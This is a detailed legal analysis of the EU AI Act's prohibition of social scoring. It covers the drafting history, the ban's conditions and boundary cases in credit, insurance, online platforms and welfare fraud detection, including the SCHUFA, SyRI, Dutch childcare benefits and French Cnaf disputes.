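# The EU AI Act's prohibition of social scoring

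## Where the ban came from and how its wording changed

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that score people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban applies to companies as well as public bodies, and a "social score" can be a number, a rank or a label. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

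The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans the practices that lawmakers thought unacceptable, including social scoring. The Act allows high-risk systems but subjects them to duties such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Some other systems carry only a duty of transparency. The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the original draft did little more than encourage voluntary codes of conduct for all remaining systems.

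An organisation's duties under the law also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a welfare agency or a bank that buys scoring software, uses a system under its own authority. The 2021 draft called deployers "users" and excluded people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from the definition (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). An agency that builds its own scoring tool can be both a provider and a deployer. The social scoring ban applies to both roles because it covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

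### Expert warnings and the example of China

The idea of a ban predates the draft law. In 2018 the Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise on its strategy. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 listed citizen scoring among the uses of AI that raised critical concerns. The group was most worried about public authorities making general assessments of people's moral character, on a large scale and across all areas of life. It treated narrower scores, such as those in schools or for driving licences, as a familiar practice that needed transparency. In June 2019 the group recommended banning mass-scale scoring of individuals.

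That recommendation is a little surprising, because two-thirds of the group's members represented industry. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that some members soon described industry pressure to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". Evidently, few European companies wanted to defend the scoring of citizens.

Europeans also associated the practice with China, whose government published a plan for a nationwide "social credit system" in 2014. A report on the negotiations in the European Business Review described social scoring as "a pervasive population control system employed in parts of China". Researchers on China describe a less unified system. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and governance at Leiden University, concluded in 2018 that it was closer to a set of initiatives with a shared logic than to a single integrated tool for social control. Much of it consists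 of records and blacklists that separate agencies keep, and a good part of it concerns companies. The best-known blacklist names people who have not complied with court judgments, often by not paying a debt, and bars them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have piloted points systems for residents, but there is no single national score for every citizen. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often confused with the state's system, is a commercial product.

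The European picture is therefore wrong about the all-seeing score and mostly wrong about AI, since a plain blacklist needs little more than a database and might not count as an AI system under the Act. It is more accurate about consequences. A debtor who cannot board a fast train suffers a penalty far removed from the dispute that put him on the list, much like the treatment in "unrelated" contexts that the Act describes.

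### The Commission's draft of April 2021

EU laws of this type begin with a proposal from the Commission. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then each adopt a position and negotiate a common text, largely in informal three-way talks known as trilogues. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The ban was much narrower at the start, as can be seen in the EU's Official Journal, where the European Parliament (2024) later printed the Commission's wording beside its own amendments.

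The draft article covered only scoring "by public authorities or on their behalf", so it did not apply to a company that scored its own customers for its own ends. The scoring also had to evaluate or classify people's "trustworthiness", which the draft did not define. Recital 17 added a further limit by referring to social scoring "for general purpose". Recitals are the numbered statements in a law's preamble, which guide its interpretation but create no rules of their own. A court could have relied on that phrase to exclude from the ban a score built for one task, such as detecting benefit fraud, even though the article itself contained no such condition.

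The rest of the draft article was similar to the Act's current text. It covered only scoring that took place "over a certain period of time" and produced a score that led to one or both of the same two kinds of bad treatment. Nearly all of the later argument was about who does the scoring and what the score measures.

A joint opinion of 18 June 2021 criticised the proposal for limiting the ban to the public sector. It came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. They argued that private companies, notably social media and cloud providers, process vast amounts of personal data and can also score people. They saw the words "over a certain period of time" as another restriction on the ban, and asked lawmakers to prohibit any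 type of social scoring.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the draft ban covered more than it appeared to. The draft did not define trustworthiness, so they defined a trustworthy person as one who will not let another down, whether through bad faith, carelessness or incompetence. Under that definition, many scoring practices were already within the draft's scope. One of their examples is the automated check of a job applicant's social media. Such a check tests both commitment and competence, and it uses data from private life in a hiring decision, so a public employer that used one to an applicant's detriment would probably have broken the ban.

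They were much less sure that anyone could apply the text. They asked whether credit card records and welfare payments would count as the same context, since both involve flows of money. The Commission's own example was a system for spotting children at risk, which would go wrong if it relied on trivial parental "misbehaviour" such as a missed doctor's appointment or a divorce. That example settles an easy case but leaves most welfare scoring open, and critics have complained about this ever since. They also worried that the words "leading to" would leave nobody clearly liable, because a vendor could blame the authority for what happened to people, while the authority could reply that the score had never fully determined its decision.

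They also saw no reason to exempt the private sector. Companies control delivery, telecommunications and transport, and a person shut out of those can suffer as badly as one who loses a state service. They concluded that the legislator needed to do more to make the provision clearly apply to anything. This is somewhat inconsistent with their claim that many practices were in scope, which relied on a broad definition of trustworthiness. No court had to adopt that definition, so it was safer to remove the word "trustworthiness" from the provision.

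### How the ban reached private actors

The Council did this first, and also extended the ban to companies. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, drafted a partial compromise after 18 member states sent written comments. A progress report of 22 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), announced that the ban would now also cover private actors. It gave as the reason that the prohibition should not stop at the public sector, which does little more than restate the change.

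The compromise text followed on 29 November, in a note from the Council of the EU (2021) under the same title. Within days, Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, noted that the presidency had extended the scoring ban to private actors and widened it from scores of "trustworthiness" to any kind of evaluation or classification of individuals. They suggested that these and other changes to Article 5 might be a first response to commentators who had found the Commission too soft on companies that manipulate consumers.

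The same text also added a sentence to recital 17 stating that the prohibition should not affect lawful evaluation of people for one or more specific purposes. The presidency did not explain the addition, but it was probably meant to reassure banks and private employers. They had little reason to worry while the ban applied only to public authorities. Once it applied to everyone and no longer depended on trustworthiness, an ordinary credit check or staff appraisal could look like a social score.

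BizToolCase's *EU common position on AI set of rules*, a page on a business website, gives a more specific reason for the extension, which is that lawmakers wanted to stop public bodies from subcontracting their scoring. This is plausible, though the source is thin, and the Commission's draft already covered scoring on an authority's behalf, so the remaining gap was narrower. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had imagined a public body consulting a trustworthiness ranking of freelancers that LinkedIn offers to all its customers. LinkedIn would not have made that ranking on the authority's behalf, and they asked whether it would be liable at all. Once the ban covered private actors, LinkedIn could no longer avoid liability simply because it is a company. The data protection authorities' argument, that companies can score people on a large scale for their own purposes, is stronger because it applies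 even where no public body is involved.

The extension then passed through two more presidencies. France produced a full compromise text in June 2022, and the Czech presidency took over the file in July. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the final version on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it as the Council's position on 6 December (Council of the EU, press release, 2022). That version drops the phrase "for general purpose". The article names no type of actor, but Recital 17 refers to scoring "by public authorities or by private actors" (Council of the EU, note to ministers, 2022).

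Parliament moved to ban private scoring later than the Council did. Its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, presented their draft report in April 2022, five months after the Slovenian text. The compromise amendments they circulated on 24 February 2023 extended the ban to private entities, as the European Business Review reported at the time, but members had not yet reached an overall political agreement on the Act. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). By then the governments had backed a ban on private scoring for six months, so the trilogues did not have to settle that point.

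### What the final negotiations kept

Parliament, like the Council, had dropped "trustworthiness" from both the article and the recital, but the two positions still differed on other points. Parliament added groups of people to the targets of scoring. It also added "inferred" characteristics to those that are "known or predicted", which brings in traits that a system deduces from other data. Its text also defined two terms. "Social scoring" would have meant evaluating or classifying people on their social behaviour, their socio-economic status or their personal or personality characteristics. "Social behaviour" would have meant the way a person "interacts with and influences other natural persons or society".

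Parliament's recital kept the words "for general purpose" but deleted the adjacent reference to public authorities. The article then covered all scorers, while the recital still hinted that the ban applied only to general-purpose scores. Parliament's text also had no counterpart to the Council's sentence on lawful evaluation.

Negotiators from both institutions reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024. The table shows the four versions side by side.

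| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the scoring (article) | "by public authorities or on their behalf" | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Who does the scoring (recital) | public authorities, or others on their behalf | public authorities or private actors | no actor named | "public or private actors" |
| What the system evaluates (article) | "trustworthiness of natural persons" | natural persons | natural persons or groups | natural persons or groups |
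| Characteristics (article) | known or predicted | known or predicted | known, inferred or predicted | known, inferred or predicted |
| "For general purpose" (recital) | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Multiple data points" (recital) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lawful evaluation spared (recital) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Definition of "social scoring" | no | no | yes | no |

The final article, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, contains none of the Commission's three limits. Its references to groups and inferred characteristics came from Parliament. In the preamble, old recital 17 became recital 31. The version in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 31* combines the Council's express mention of private actors with Parliament's reference to the "multiple data points" on which a score rests. Parliament had also changed the recital to say that scoring systems "violate" dignity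 and non-discrimination, rather than "may violate" them, but the negotiators restored "may".

The final Act dropped Parliament's two definitions, so it bans certain uses of a "social score" without defining social scoring and leaves regulators and courts to decide what "social behaviour" means. The removal of "socio-economic status" may matter in practice, because the ban can now apply to a score based only on income or neighbourhood only if that score counts as an evaluation of behaviour or personal characteristics.

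The Council's sentence on lawful evaluation survived with small changes. It now ends Recital 31 and states that the ban should not affect evaluations of people carried out "for a specific purpose" in accordance with EU and national law. This restores, in a weaker form, the idea that the negotiators had removed from the start of the recital. A defender of a scoring system, who could have argued in 2021 that it served no general purpose, can now argue that it serves a specific one, but must also show that the evaluation is lawful.

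## The conditions of the ban, one by one

Article 5(1)(c) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that evaluate or classify people, or groups of people, "over a certain period of time". The ban applies only if the evaluation rests on their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics", and the resulting social score leads to bad treatment of at least one of two kinds. Point (i) covers treatment in social contexts "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected". Point (ii) covers treatment "that is unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity". In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus added two other bans to Article 5 but left the scoring ban unchanged, as the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital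 Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The Act does not define most of these terms. The Commission's AI Office consulted the public before issuing guidance, and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, counted the answers in its *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025). Respondents could choose several terms to have clarified. Of the 383 respondents, 168 wanted clarification of what it means to evaluate people on their behaviour or characteristics, 146 of unrelated contexts, 142 of detrimental treatment and 134 of disproportionate treatment. Nearly half of the respondents were AI providers, deployers or industry bodies, so some were probably looking for reassurance about their own products.

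The ban applies only if all of its conditions are met, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

### An AI system on the market or in use

A provider places a system on the market when it first supplies the system commercially in the EU, for money or free of charge. Offering access online counts as supply. Putting into service includes an organisation's first use of its own tool. The European Commission's example is an authority that builds a scoring system in-house to predict fraud among recipients of household allowances. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission interprets it broadly, to include misuse. A vendor's terms and conditions would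 therefore not protect a customer who ignored them and ran a banned scoring scheme.

The Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who runs it, so it can cover a contractor working for an intelligence agency but not a police force fighting ordinary crime. If the agency lent its software to a welfare office, even temporarily, that use would come under the Act.

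The harder threshold is the definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) requires a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system does not have to be able to adapt after release. Inference separates AI from ordinary software, and recital 12 excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A points table that officials wrote themselves, such as one that deducts five points for every late library book, is therefore outside the Act even if a computer calculates the score.

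Some rule-based scores do count as AI systems, however. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include expert systems, which reason from knowledge that human specialists have encoded. One example is an early medical program that draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Such a program also consists of rules that people wrote, so it is hard to say when a long list of rules becomes an expert system.

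Simple statistical methods are harder to classify. Logistic regression, a long-established method in credit scoring, gives each fact about a person a weight based on past cases, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The European Commission says the definition does not cover systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It reasons that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. It also excludes predictors that a basic statistical rule can match, such as one that always forecasts the historical average.

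The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected within days. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it argued that the exclusion covers regression only as an aid to optimisation, and that a regression used to decide who gets public assistance is still an AI system. It also found a contradiction with recital 12, under which a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". It added that the age of a technique should be irrelevant.

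ICCL has the better argument. The European Commission itself lists fraud detection systems that learn from labelled transactions as examples of AI, and a regression fitted to past fraud cases learns in the same way. But the disputed passages are still in the version of July 2025, so an agency that uses an old-fashioned scorecard can argue that the ban does not apply to it. If a court agreed, an authority could avoid the ban by choosing a simpler model.

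### Evaluation over a period of time

Evaluation involves some judgement about a person. The European Commission treats classification as the broader term, which includes sorting people by age or height without judging them. Evaluation overlaps with profiling, which EU data protection law defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. The credit score in the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment was profiling of this kind, and the Commission thinks such a score can meet this condition of the ban.

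Lawmakers kept the phrase "over a certain period of time" despite the data protection authorities' objection, but the European Commission has since made this condition easier to meet. In the article, the phrase describes the evaluation, which could mean that the scoring itself must continue for some time. The Commission applies it to the data instead. A system that calculates a single score from two years of records would therefore meet the condition, while a one-off grade from one specific setting, such as a driving test, would not.

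The Commission gives the example of a refugee camp where a migration authority runs a partly automated surveillance system with cameras and motion sensors. If the data spans a period of time and the system assesses whether particular migrants are likely to abscond, the time condition is met. The ban may then apply, but only if the other conditions are also met, so someone would still have to show what happened to the migrants with bad scores. The Commission sets no minimum period, but it warns against circumvention, which could include splitting continuous monitoring into supposedly separate checks.

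"Social behaviour" is also a broad term on this reading. It covers volunteering and attending cultural events, as well as whether people pay their debts or obey traffic rules. The list of personal characteristics is longer and ranges from sex, ethnicity and health to job performance and type of car. It also includes income, address and economic situation, so it largely covers "socio-economic status", a term in Parliament's draft that was dropped from the final Act. "Personality characteristics" mostly means the same as "personal characteristics", though it can also suggest a profile of someone as a certain type of person.

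Known, inferred and predicted characteristics all count for the ban. The European Commission describes known characteristics as information that someone has given to the system and that can usually be verified, such as an address. A system infers a characteristic by deriving it from other information, such as an illness from a person's purchases. It predicts one by estimating it from patterns with less than full accuracy. The last two categories overlap, since inferences are often wrong too. The category can still affect whether a score is fair.

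Almost any fact about a person seems to count as behaviour or a characteristic under these definitions. This part of the article therefore excludes very little, and most disputes will be about what happens to people after they are scored.

### How a score leads to bad treatment

The score must cause the treatment, but it need not be the only cause. An authority cannot escape the ban just by having an official sign off every decision. When a human also assesses the case, the European Commission asks whether the AI-generated score plays "a sufficiently important role in the final decision", but it does not define "sufficiently important". An authority has a much stronger case that the ban does not apply if its officials regularly depart from the score after a fresh look at the file than if they confirm nearly every result, so it should record how often they disagree with the system.

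One organisation can also produce the score while another acts on it, as when a public authority obtains a credit assessment from a specialist company. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that the vendor and the authority would blame each other. The Commission interprets the ban to mean that both can be liable, each within its own responsibilities, but they could still dispute where one's responsibility ends.

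This condition is met if the treatment is either detrimental, meaning that the person suffers some harm, or unfavourable, meaning only that the person fares worse than others. Being singled out for inspection is therefore enough. A family that passes a fraud check may have lost only time, but it has still fared worse than neighbours who were not checked. The treatment also need not amount to discrimination in the legal sense, which usually depends on a protected ground such as sex or ethnic origin.

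The law firm Freshfields has called the European Commission's approach to the banned practices "notably broad", and the guidelines do go further than the text of the scoring ban on two points. On one, the article covers a social score "leading to" bad treatment, while the Commission also includes scores "capable of leading" to it, even if nobody has suffered yet. This makes sense for a vendor, because a sale comes before any treatment and a ban on selling would otherwise have little effect. It is less convincing for a deployer that has calculated scores for a year and never acted on them. Lawmakers expressly included systems "reasonably likely to cause" harm in Article 5's bans on manipulation and exploitation but did not do so in the scoring ban, and a defendant could rely on that difference.

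The Commission says the ban may also cover preferential treatment, because a benefit for some people implies less favourable treatment of everyone else. Its examples are supported employment programmes and priority for housing or resettlement. The argument is sound for scarce goods, since a flat that goes to a high scorer is not available to the next family on the list. If it applied to everything, each shop discount would count as unfavourable treatment of the customers who did not get it. Most such schemes would then fall outside the ban only if they did not meet the next condition, which requires the treatment to be out of context, unjustified or disproportionate.

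### Unrelated contexts and disproportionate treatment

Only one of these two conditions has to be met. The unrelated-context condition concerns data from one part of life that is used in another. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius connected it to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. They thought the condition was meant to avoid banning reputation systems, which use people's conduct in one setting to guide others in the same setting.

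The European Commission illustrates this condition with a tax authority that selects returns for closer inspection. The authority may consider taxpayers' income and property, but not their social habits or internet connections. Similarly, a labour agency that decides who gets help finding work may consider age and education, but marital status, chronic illness and addiction have no apparent connection with that purpose.

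These examples depart slightly from the test lawmakers wrote. Under the article, what matters is where the data came from and where the bad treatment happens, but the Commission mostly considers whether the data is relevant to the purpose of the score. For example, a labour agency might learn of an applicant's marital status in its own interview. The Commission would object to the agency using it, even though the data was collected and used in the same context. A relevance test is still easier to apply than one that depends on the boundaries of a "context".

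Treating relevance as the test also helps with a problem raised in *Social Scoring Systems in the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), a legal commentary. An AI system can start with data from the proper context and find unforeseen correlations in it, which then feed into the score. It is then hard to know whether the system is still working within "the same context". For example, a bank's payment records might reveal a customer's illness. If relevance is the test, the bank has to explain what the illness has to do with the loan, wherever the information came from.

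*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares this part of the ban to purpose limitation, the principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that organisations must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways. An unexpected reuse of data will often breach both laws. But an improper transfer of data breaches the scoring ban only if the person is also treated badly.

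*Social Scoring Systems in the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that the proportionality condition applies even when the data never leaves its original context. To assess proportionality, the European Commission weighs the severity of the consequences, including any interference with fundamental rights, against the gravity of the person's behaviour and the aim of the measure. It also refers to fairness and social justice. One of its examples develops the child-protection case from 2021. In this version, the agency takes some children from their families over parental lapses as minor as a traffic fine. According to CEPS, many respondents had asked for clear thresholds as well as examples. The Commission provided only examples, which are too extreme to help much with ordinary cases.

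### One example through every condition

The Commission's fullest example of disproportionate treatment is a municipality that uses AI to score how trustworthy its residents are. The system counts late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day, late payment of local taxes and too little volunteering. Residents with low scores go on a blacklist, lose public benefits, and face other serious penalties and closer surveillance.

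This example meets every condition. The municipality uses an AI system to evaluate residents' social behaviour over a period of time. The low score leads to a loss of benefits that is far out of proportion to an overdue book. The unrelated-context limb probably applies too, since borrowing books has nothing to do with entitlement to benefits. Each case in the table changes one fact of the example.

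| Change to the example | Does the ban still apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials replace the AI with a fixed points table | No | A fixed table is not an AI system |
| The city fits a logistic regression to past cases | Disputed | The definition guidelines are unclear about regression |
| The city grades each resident once, on a single day's conduct in one setting | Probably not | The data does not span a period of time |
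| The system predicts which streets need more bins | No | It does not score people |
| Staff see the score but give it almost no weight | No | The score does not lead to the treatment |
| The system is running, but the city has not yet penalised anyone | Yes, on the Commission's reading | The score is capable of leading to bad treatment |
| High scorers move up the housing list and nobody loses benefits | Probably, on the Commission's reading | Other applicants have to wait longer |

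Either limb can be met without the other, as the example of a library shows. Suppose the library scores borrowers on their late returns and gives unreliable ones shorter loans. The ban does not apply, because the data and the treatment belong to the same context and the response is mild. If the library instead excluded people for life after two late returns, the ban would apply because the penalty would be disproportionate, even though the context would be the same. Now suppose the library keeps the shorter loans but passes its scores to the benefits office, which picks low scorers for a routine check of their files. Library records have no bearing on benefits, so the unrelated-context limb applies even if the check is a small and proportionate burden.

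The drafting leaves a gap in one last variation, where the city scores residents on age, income and nationality from its own benefits files instead of on their conduct. Residents with low scores still lose their benefits. On a literal reading, the unrelated-context limb does not apply, because the data was already in the benefits system. The proportionality limb compares the treatment with people's "social behaviour or its gravity", and here there is no behaviour to compare it with.

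A court could conclude that the proportionality limb does not cover scores based on personal characteristics. Recital 31, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, gives this reading some support because it measures the treatment only against "the gravity of their social behaviour". But the article applies both limbs to scores based on characteristics, and this reading would leave the proportionality limb with no effect on them. At the other extreme, a court could hold that any worse treatment is disproportionate when a person has done nothing. A life insurer could then hardly charge older customers more, which lawmakers cannot have intended when they left lawful evaluations outside the ban.

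The comparison with behaviour probably applies only to "disproportionate", and not to "unjustified". Treatment can be disproportionate to someone's behaviour, but "unjustified to their social behaviour" is not normal English. The European Commission appears to favour this reading, since it gives the lack of a legitimate aim as an example of unjustified treatment. It also objects to a system that uses family status and level of education to detect fraud in student housing grants, because these criteria seem neither relevant nor justified. On this reading, the city would need a good reason for linking each characteristic to the loss of benefits, and it is hard to see what that reason could be for nationality if the residents are otherwise entitled to the money.

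## Which scoring remains lawful, and why the line is disputed

Banks, insurers and welfare agencies can cite recital 31, which states that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose, but it gives them limited protection. A recital cannot create an exception that the article lacks, and an evaluation that meets every condition of the ban is not lawful. At most, the recital gives a court a reason to interpret the conditions with ordinary, regulated scoring in mind.

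In the European Commission's view, a score stays outside the ban if it serves a specific purpose, uses data from a related context and leads only to justified and proportionate treatment. These conditions are the reverse of the ban's own, so they give a scorer no separate defence. A law for the scorer's own sector is more useful, especially if it lists the data the scorer may use. Complying with the Act's duties for high-risk systems may also help, although lawmakers have since delayed those duties. The Act lists credit scoring and decisions on public benefits as high-risk uses, which would make little sense if the ban already covered all such scoring and decisions.

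The ban protects people, so a rating of a company does not normally count as social scoring unless it adds up the behaviour of the employees and directly affects them. Passengers' star ratings of drivers fall outside the ban because they only collect human opinions, but they may be covered once a platform combines them with other data in an AI system. The Commission would also allow the police to score people on data from many contexts if the data is relevant to fighting crime and the treatment is proportionate. However, a separate ban in Article 5 limits predictions that someone will commit a crime.

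### Credit scores

Europe's leading case on scoring predates the AI Act and concerns data protection. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice.

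In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Court had never interpreted this article before. The Court held that scoring by the credit agency SCHUFA was profiling, because the agency assigned a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicted her behaviour from theirs. It also held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

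The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The same reasoning should make it harder for an agency to escape the scoring ban by attributing the decision to its clients, and the Commission cites the judgment for this purpose.

The judgment does not outlaw credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The AI Act was not yet law, so the Court had no reason to consider the scoring ban.

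Whether scoring is lawful under the ban depends mostly on the data used. The European Commission accepts credit scores based on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, provided that they are relevant and the lender complies with consumer law. But it considers the ban to cover a private agency's AI system that decides who gets a housing loan on the basis of unrelated personal characteristics. Unlike income and debts, a person's taste in music does not affect whether she can repay, even if people who share it happen to default more often.

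The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 turns this idea into rules. Lenders must assess customers on accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate to the nature, length, value and risks of the loan. This information can include evidence of income, assets, debts and other commitments, but not sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin or religion, and lenders may not obtain it from social networks. The directive was due to apply only from 20 November 2026, so the clearest of these sectoral rules did not bind lenders for the ban's first 21 months.

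Even with such rules, it is hard to say what makes data relevant. The German law at issue in the SCHUFA case requires data to be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and forbids scores based on addresses alone. Yet an address could pass the statistical test if people on certain streets repay less often. When the Commission objects to "unrelated" characteristics, it seems to want an understandable connection with repayment as well as a correlation, but it never says so.

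### Insurance and shopping platforms

The Commission allows a car insurer to raise a customer's premium if a device in the car shows speeding or other unsafe driving, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk. It would not allow a life insurer to use AI to refuse applicants or charge them more based on spending data collected from a bank.

The car insurer has the easier case, because bad driving causes accidents and the customer has chosen a tariff based on driving. But the life insurer could reply that spending on cigarettes or alcohol also helps predict how long a customer will live. The Commission avoids this argument by stipulating that the bank data is unrelated to eligibility for insurance. The article itself offers a better answer, because its test depends on where the data came from, and people do not pay by card so that a life insurer can assess them. The Commission prefers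 to test whether the data is relevant, which widens the ban in some cases but could narrow it here.

The Commission accepts an online shopping platform that scores customers on their purchases and returns. Customers who buy a lot and return little get faster returns, or refunds without sending the goods back. The Commission considers these advantages a proportionate reward, and other customers keep the standard returns process. This partly addresses the worry that every discount could count as unfavourable treatment of those who do not get it.

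A platform that closed the accounts of customers who return too much would be harder to defend. EU law generally gives online shoppers 14 days to change their minds, so the platform would be punishing people for using a legal right. Whether closing an account is "disproportionate" would depend on how much the customer returned, whether they abused the system and how much they needed the platform. The Commission says platforms may profile users for safety reasons, but only if the consequences are proportionate to the misbehaviour. It also accepts targeted advertising based on relevant data, such as a user's preferences, unless it leads to harms such as exploitative price differences.

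### Welfare and tax fraud

Welfare scoring causes the most serious disputes, since claimants often need the money and cannot get it elsewhere. The Commission accepts that checking claims is a legitimate aim, so an agency may estimate the risk of fraud from lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit. It may not use facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality, behaviour on social media or performance at work.

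The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the background to one of the Commission's examples of banned scoring. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud, stopped their benefits and demanded large repayments. The scandal involved tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. In the Commission's example, an AI system selects families using criteria such as low income and dual nationality and labels some of them as guilty of "deliberate intent/gross negligence". Those families lose their benefits and cannot use the normal arrangements for paying off debts.

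The Commission says such a system would meet both limbs of the ban. In the real scandal, officials also demanded full repayment for small mistakes, and the courts upheld this for years. A ban on the scoring would have changed who came under suspicion but would not have softened the penalties.

The tax authority also kept a fraud register, the FSV, with data from its own systems, other authorities and third parties. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found this processing had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. The Council of State later held that a person on the register could go to court to challenge a letter refusing him compensation. Both decisions rested on laws other than the AI Act.

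SyRI was a separate Dutch system that is often discussed alongside the scandal. It combined government data on matters such as work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud, and authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected in particular to the system's secrecy, since neither they nor the people concerned could check how the risk model worked.

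Poland used its system to decide who got help rather than whom to suspect. From 2014, job centres used registration data and an interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, and those in the third could get only limited support. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a minister had set the profiling rules, which should have been set by statute. The government then abandoned it. The Commission compares the system with the labour agency in its examples of banned scoring, but the Polish system added up points for fixed answers, so it might not have counted as AI.

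The largest current dispute is in France, over the algorithm of the national family allowance fund, Cnaf. Every month the algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). A low income, unemployment, disability benefits and the minimum income benefit raise a person's score. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) objects in particular to the algorithm's treatment of disabled people. Fifteen organisations, including Amnesty, took the dispute to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more have joined them. The French ombudsman also found the algorithm discriminatory, in an opinion sent to the court in October 2025.

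A high score does not stop anyone's benefits, but it makes an inspection much more likely. In *Mémoire en observations*, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), calculates that high scores led to checks on about 1.9 per cent of households in 2021. Inspectors do not see the scores, but the highest-scoring files come first on their lists. He quotes minutes of the fund's own ethics committee, according to which inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1 per cent.

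Cnaf describes the algorithm as a statistical aid that helps it correct errors, limit overpayments and find people who have received too little. It has used a new version since January 2026 and has published the source code. In court, it argued that it needs the disputed data anyway to calculate benefits. It also argued that its targeting naturally concerns poorer households more than richer ones, and that random selection would only put different pressure on certain groups.

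The lawyer has a good reply to the first point. Using a disability to calculate a benefit treats nobody worse, but using it to choose whom to inspect does. The second point is stronger against the plaintiffs, because errors may well be more common in benefits that depend on a changing income, but it does not show that the choice of criteria is fair. Minutes published by Cnaf (2025) record that the Council of Europe has urged states since 2017 to give up such targeting. According to the committee, that would mean choosing files at random, or at least justifying the targeting very rigorously.

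The brief in the French case relies on Article 22 of the GDPR, the SCHUFA judgment and equality law. None of its main headings concerns the AI Act, so the case does not test the scoring ban. One reason may be that the refusal the plaintiffs are challenging dates from September 2024, before the ban applied. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026 and wants the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. No ruling seems to have followed so far.

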